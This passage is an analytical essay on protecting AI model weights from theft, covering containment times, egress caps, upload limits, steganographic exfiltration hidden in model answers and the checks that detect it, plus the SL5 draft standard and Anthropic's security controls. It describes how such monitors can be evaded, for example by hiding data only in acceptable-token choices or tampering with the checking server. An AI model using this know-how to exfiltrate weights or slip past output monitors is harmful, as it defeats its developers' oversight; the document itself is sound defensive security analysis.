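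The rule also assumes that the developer watches all stages equally closely. In an earlier example, containment took 6 hours on average while the thief was on the server with the weights and 24 hours elsewhere, which gave a theft probability of 26%. Doubling the length of the server stage lowers this to 17%, while doubling any other stage lowers it only to 21%. Delay reduces the risk of theft more where detection is good, so investing in either one makes the other more effective.

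Making a step harder helps less if the thief can avoid it. In the attack tree example, he could enter through a software flaw in 1 hour or a deceptive email in 3. If the developer makes the flaw 12 hours slower to exploit, he switches to the email and loses only 2 hours. The theft probability falls from 49% to 45%, rather than to the 33% expected if he had no other route. If the email also took 1 hour, he would lose no time. Faster containment works against both routes, as long as the developer can detect the thief on each.

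### When attackers work faster

Automation shortens the stages. If AI lets the thief in the running example complete each one five times as fast, in 1.2 hours, his chance of success rises from 41% to 82%. To bring it back to 41%, the developer has to cut containment time by the same factor, from 24 hours to 4.8. A fivefold speedup is plausible, since the newer of the two OpenAI models in the Zero Energy tests was already 2.8 times as fast as the older one.

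The 4.8 hours must cover both detection and response. If the developer detects the faster thief instantly but people still need 12 hours on average to shut him out, he succeeds 68% of the time. Better sensors can't solve that problem, because detection already takes no time. The developer would have to automate at least the first part of the response, such as blocking a connection, and accept that the automated response will sometimes block legitimate work.

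Thinking faster doesn't speed up every part of a theft. If the thief completes the first three stages in 1.2 hours each but still needs 6 hours on average to send out the file, his chance of success is 69%, compared with 82% if the transfer also took 1.2 hours. The transfer is then the longest stage, and it is the one whose speed the developer can control.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress cap is an enforced limit on how much data can leave a protected system per unit of time. The time a thief needs to send out the weights is at least the size of the file divided by the cap. For a file of 1 terabyte and a constant containment rate averaging 24 hours, the factor for the last stage is:

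| Cap | Transfer time | Chance of finishing before containment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes per second | 2.8 hours | 0.89 |
| 10 megabytes per second | 28 hours | 0.31 |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 0.00001 |

Each tenfold reduction in the cap raises the factor to the tenth power. The first reduction helps a fair amount, and the second nearly rules out theft over the network. If the thief must also get through three earlier 6-hour stages, his overall chance of success is 46% with the highest cap and about five in a million with the lowest.

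Few other obstacles could achieve this, because their delay is random. If a software barrier held up the thief for 11.6 days on average, with an exponential distribution, he would still get through before containment 8% of the time, sometimes within a few hours. A cap sets a minimum time that luck, skill and better tools don't reduce. Compression shortens the transfer, as Brown and colleagues showed, so the developer should base the cap on the smallest file that would still be useful to a thief.

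The figure of 0.00001 is too optimistic because it depends on the rare cases in which containment takes more than eleven days. Two of the earlier containment-time distributions also have a mean of 24 hours but give much higher factors, 0.001 for the mix of fast and slow cases and 0.01 for the log-normal. If the developer never detects 1% of intrusions, the factor can't fall below 0.01. A low cap still makes theft much harder in all these cases, but almost all the remaining risk comes from intrusions that go unnoticed for a long time.

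### Every way out counts

A cap works only if it limits the combined rate of all outlets. If a hundred servers hold the weights and each may send 1 megabyte per second, a thief who controls them all can send a different hundredth of the file from each and finish in 2.8 hours, as if the cap were 100 megabytes per second. A person who copies the file to a drive and carries it out of the building in ten minutes moves data at 1.7 gigabytes per second.

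Weights can also be stolen through backups. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a thief who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a separate storage service and then needs to get only the key out of the main system. A 32-byte key passes through a cap of 1 megabyte per second in a fraction of a millisecond, so capping its servers may not protect a developer that stores backups elsewhere.

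Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* goes further by considering a limit on the total data that leaves during a model's lifetime. If that total is smaller than the weights, a thief can't send them out over the network even if nobody ever detects him, so detection time doesn't matter for that route.

Whether such a limit is practical depends on how much text the model has to send out. Redwood Research argues that a developer's best model may generate roughly as many tokens (words or parts of words) as it has parameters, though the ratio is very uncertain. If people used the model far more than that, the developer would have had good reason to spend more on training a better one. The argument doesn't apply to smaller, cheaper models, which developers often build to produce huge amounts of text.

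The data center could also compress the text. In Redwood Research's scheme, a weaker model, whose theft the developer could tolerate, runs both inside and outside the protected area. Both copies predict what the strong model will write, and the inner system sends only enough information to correct the predictions. In the optimistic case, each token takes up 0.1 bits. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters stored in 1 terabyte and generates 10 trillion tokens. At 4 bytes per token, the text takes up 40 terabytes, 40 times the size of the weights. At 0.1 bits per token, it takes up 125 gigabytes, an eighth of their size.

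The post's author, who is not a security expert, gave a 25% chance that the proposal could fairly cheaply force a thief to break into the building, and a 60% chance that compression and upload limits would at least be a useful line of defense. Even a perfect upload limit would not stop an intruder from staying inside the data center and running the model there without any monitoring.

The post also describes how a developer can make slow transfers harder by regularly rearranging the neurons in a model, without changing what the model does. Pieces of the file copied on different days then don't fit together unless the thief can undo the rearrangement. If he can't, he has to start over after each rearrangement, like the thief in the earlier example who had to resend the whole file after every interruption.

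### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

The thief that Brown and colleagues consider hides the weights in a model's ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three settings for this kind of theft:

- In fast exfiltration, the weights are gone before anyone can intervene, for example because 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of them.
- In intermediate exfiltration, the theft takes days or weeks, so a response team can detect it and may be able to stop it.
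- In slow exfiltration, the theft takes months or years, and the model may no longer be valuable when the thief has all of it.

The right investment depends on the setting. Human responders are too slow to stop a fast theft, so the developer needs a cap or an automatic block. In the intermediate setting, faster detection and response can stop the theft in time. In the slow setting, the model loses value during the theft, so delay can help even if nobody ever finds the thief. A developer can move a theft from the fast setting to the intermediate or slow one by making its steps harder.

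Rinberg and colleagues designed a scheme to detect data hidden in a model's answers. A model picks each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Another computer with the same model, question and seed should therefore pick almost the same tokens. The developer records every question, answer and seed, and an isolated server checks a random sample by regenerating the answers. If a thief has changed tokens to hide data in them, the answers no longer match.

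The match is never perfect, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group their calculations. In about 2% of positions in the experiments, more than one token could plausibly have come from an honest server. The checking server therefore scores how likely each token was, given the seed, and flags the unlikely ones. A thief who wants to avoid flags can hide data only in choices between acceptable tokens. If n tokens are acceptable at a position, the choice can carry at most log₂ n bits. Two acceptable tokens allow one bit, while the model's whole vocabulary would allow about 16.

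Rinberg and colleagues tested the scheme on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 questions from real chats and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, a thief who avoids detection could use less than 0.5% of the capacity he would otherwise have, so the theft would take more than 200 times as long. If the weights take up 1 terabyte and the service sends out about that much each day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one.

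The result is a calculated upper limit on how much data a thief could send out, and no attackers tried to beat the scheme. The limit holds only if the thief can't tamper with the checking server, the records or the random numbers, can't predict which answers the server will check, and has no other way to send data out. The experiments also didn't settle whether a thief could choose questions that give him more acceptable tokens than ordinary chats do.

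The 200-day delay also doesn't stop the thief by itself. By design, the scheme doesn't catch a thief who steals slowly enough, so something else has to find him in the meantime. At the detection rate that Brown and colleagues assume, 0.1% per day, he would still be undetected after 200 days 82% of the time. If half of such thieves were instead discovered within 122 days, the median that Mandiant reported for espionage, and the daily chance of detection were constant, he would last 200 days 32% of the time, compared with 99% for a one-day theft. The delay is therefore worth much more to a developer that is good at finding intruders in other ways, or whose models lose their value within a few months.

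Checking answers for hidden data can take fairly little compute, because the server processes a finished answer all at once, which uses the hardware several times more efficiently than writing it token by token. The server also doesn't need to check every answer. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

False alarms may be the bigger problem. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-positive rate as below 10⁻² (one honest token in 100) in one place and below 10⁻²% (one in 10,000) in another. A service that sends 1 terabyte of text a day, at 4 bytes per token, sends 250 billion tokens. Checking 1% of them would flag up to 250,000 honest tokens a day at the lower rate and 25 million at the higher one. Nobody could investigate each of these, so the developer has to combine the scores by user, machine or period before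 raising an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how to do this, because it depends on how the thief spreads out the stolen data. A developer could also respond automatically, for example by regenerating suspicious answers or limiting the output of accounts that receive many flagged tokens.

### What standards and developers require

RAND defines its five security levels by the attackers a developer can keep out. As Rinberg and colleagues summarize, the first level covers amateurs, the second professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort, and the third crime syndicates and insiders. The fourth covers most standard operations by the leading state-level hacking organizations, and the fifth their top-priority operations. These definitions don't translate directly into a containment time or an egress cap. Two developers could aim for the same level, one by detecting intruders within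 minutes and the other by making the transfer take months.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have drafted detailed requirements for the fifth level. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars.

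Their draft relies more on hard steps than on fast detection. All systems that use the weights sit in a "weight enclave", a separate part of a network with no connection to the outside world. Only tested and digitally signed programs may run there. Hardware must limit how fast data can leave the enclave, so that theft is infeasible within an acceptable time even if nobody notices it. Each enclave must fit inside one building, and larger transfers between buildings must travel on encrypted drives. The draft adds traffic monitoring and searches for hidden data, but the hardware limit has to work without them.

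The draft doesn't yet specify the cap, and Thiergart and colleagues list the threshold among their open questions. For 1 terabyte to take at least a year to transfer, the cap would have to be about 32 kilobytes per second for the whole enclave. At 4 bytes per token, that allows 8,000 tokens per second. Developers could save some of this capacity by keeping a model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the final answer. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap assumes the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. If they aren't, a developer would need other protections.

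The draft sets response times for physical alarms, based on US government rules for rooms that hold classified material. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if the material is accessible in the room, and within 15 if it is in locked containers. By the logic of the critical detection point, an alarm is useful only if the intruder still needs more time than the guards take to respond. For network intrusions, the draft refers to a general US catalogue of security controls and has no section on incident response. A developer could therefore meet the draft's specific requirements without showing how fast it can shut out a hacker.

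Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has adopted some similar measures at a lower level. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls, including "preliminary" egress caps. Anthropic aims to lower the caps until a thief would find it very difficult to send out the weights before being detected, even after breaking into many other systems. Security systems can also block a connection when they detect unusual traffic, which would make the response almost immediate. Employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically.

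Setting the caps also helped with detection, because Anthropic had to find out what data leaves its systems and why, which made it easier to recognize traffic that doesn't belong. A hard step can therefore shorten detection time. This effect is left out of the product formula, which treats the two as separate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) promises to maintain or improve these protections. For more dangerous capabilities, such as AI that can automate AI research, it recommends that the whole industry reach roughly RAND's fourth level, but Anthropic doesn't commit to doing so regardless of what its competitors do. Its own plans for that stage include collecting records of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for security threats. This is an investment in detection, and it might also help when there are too many alerts for human analysts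 to review.

### Requirements and measured performance

All these documents describe what developers should do or have installed, but not how well it works, so outsiders can't use them to calculate the probability of theft. Anthropic's 2025 report gives neither the size of its egress caps nor the time its staff need to detect and remove an intruder. There may be good reasons to withhold these figures, since a thief who knows the cap can plan around it. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details, partly to avoid telling attackers about current protections, while employees and the board see the full text.

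Current practice appears to fall short of the recommendations, judging by the few available figures. The security reviews reported by the Financial Times put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third level, not the fourth. OpenAI's responders took between 5.6 and 12.9 hours to contain the agents after the alert on 19 July.

Those hours allow a rough check on an egress cap. If a developer with OpenAI's response time detects a transfer the moment it starts and takes 12.9 hours to respond, the cap must be below about 22 megabytes per second to keep a 1-terabyte file from getting out. If the response takes 5.6 hours, a cap of just under 50 megabytes per second is enough. Any delay in detection lowers these limits. A developer could do this calculation with its own response times, ideally using its slowest drill instead of the average.

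A cap is easier to test than most other defenses because developers can try to send a large dummy file through every exit and measure how long it takes. The controls that Thiergart and colleagues build on require such tests, although each organization decides how often to run them. The results don't depend on the testers' hacking skill, as long as they know every exit.

### Which investment to choose

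The answer depends on the share of intrusions that the developer never detects. In the earlier example of a developer that misses 20% of them, halving the containment time lowers the theft probability from 53% to 36%, while halving the share of missed intrusions lowers it only to 47%. For a developer that already contains detected intrusions in 6 hours, halving the share of missed intrusions helps more, lowering the theft probability from 25% to 16%, compared with 21% from halving the containment time. A developer that responds quickly should therefore spend more on detecting the intrusions it now misses.

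To stop an undetected thief, a step must either be impossible for him to complete or delay him until the model has lost its value. If requiring a second person's approval stops half of all thieves, the theft probability in the example falls from 53% to 26%, because the requirement also stops thieves whom nobody would have noticed.

A slow response is a reason to lengthen the final step rather than speed up detection. Suppose the response always takes 12 hours. Even with instant detection, the thief in the running example has a 14% chance of finishing within those 12 hours. If sending out the file takes more than 12 hours, he fails whenever the developer detects him before the transfer begins. The developer could get the same result by shortening the response, but that may require staff who are ready to act at night and on weekends.

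Insiders also strengthen the case for harder steps. An employee who already has access to the weights can skip the first three stages, which raises the chance of a successful theft in the running example from 41% to 80%. With only one stage left, doubling its length helps exactly as much as halving containment time, so faster containment loses its advantage. It is also harder to achieve, because an insider's actions look like normal work. An egress cap slows an insider only if they use the network, so the developer also needs to control drives and other physical exits. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two authorized people to be present in the secure area at all times. Anthropic's 2025 protections are not meant to stop insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

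False alarms are another reason to prefer a hard step. More sensitive sensors can give analysts more alerts to review, while a cap on network traffic works without an analyst. But the cap also restricts legitimate traffic, which burdens researchers and customers instead of the security team. Under the SL5 draft, for example, a developer might no longer be able to train one model across several distant data centers, or might have to carry updates between them on drives once a day.

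How much a cap would restrict a public service depends mainly on how much text the service has to send. A service that sends 1 terabyte a day needs an average of 11.6 megabytes per second, which would let a thief take 1 terabyte of weights in a day. A cap that stretches the theft to a year would allow only 2.7 gigabytes a day. If the text could be compressed to 0.1 bits per token, Redwood Research's optimistic figure, the service would need about 3.1 gigabytes a day, which is almost low enough to fit under that cap. Without such compression, the developer would have to keep a much higher cap and rely on detecting the thief within hours.
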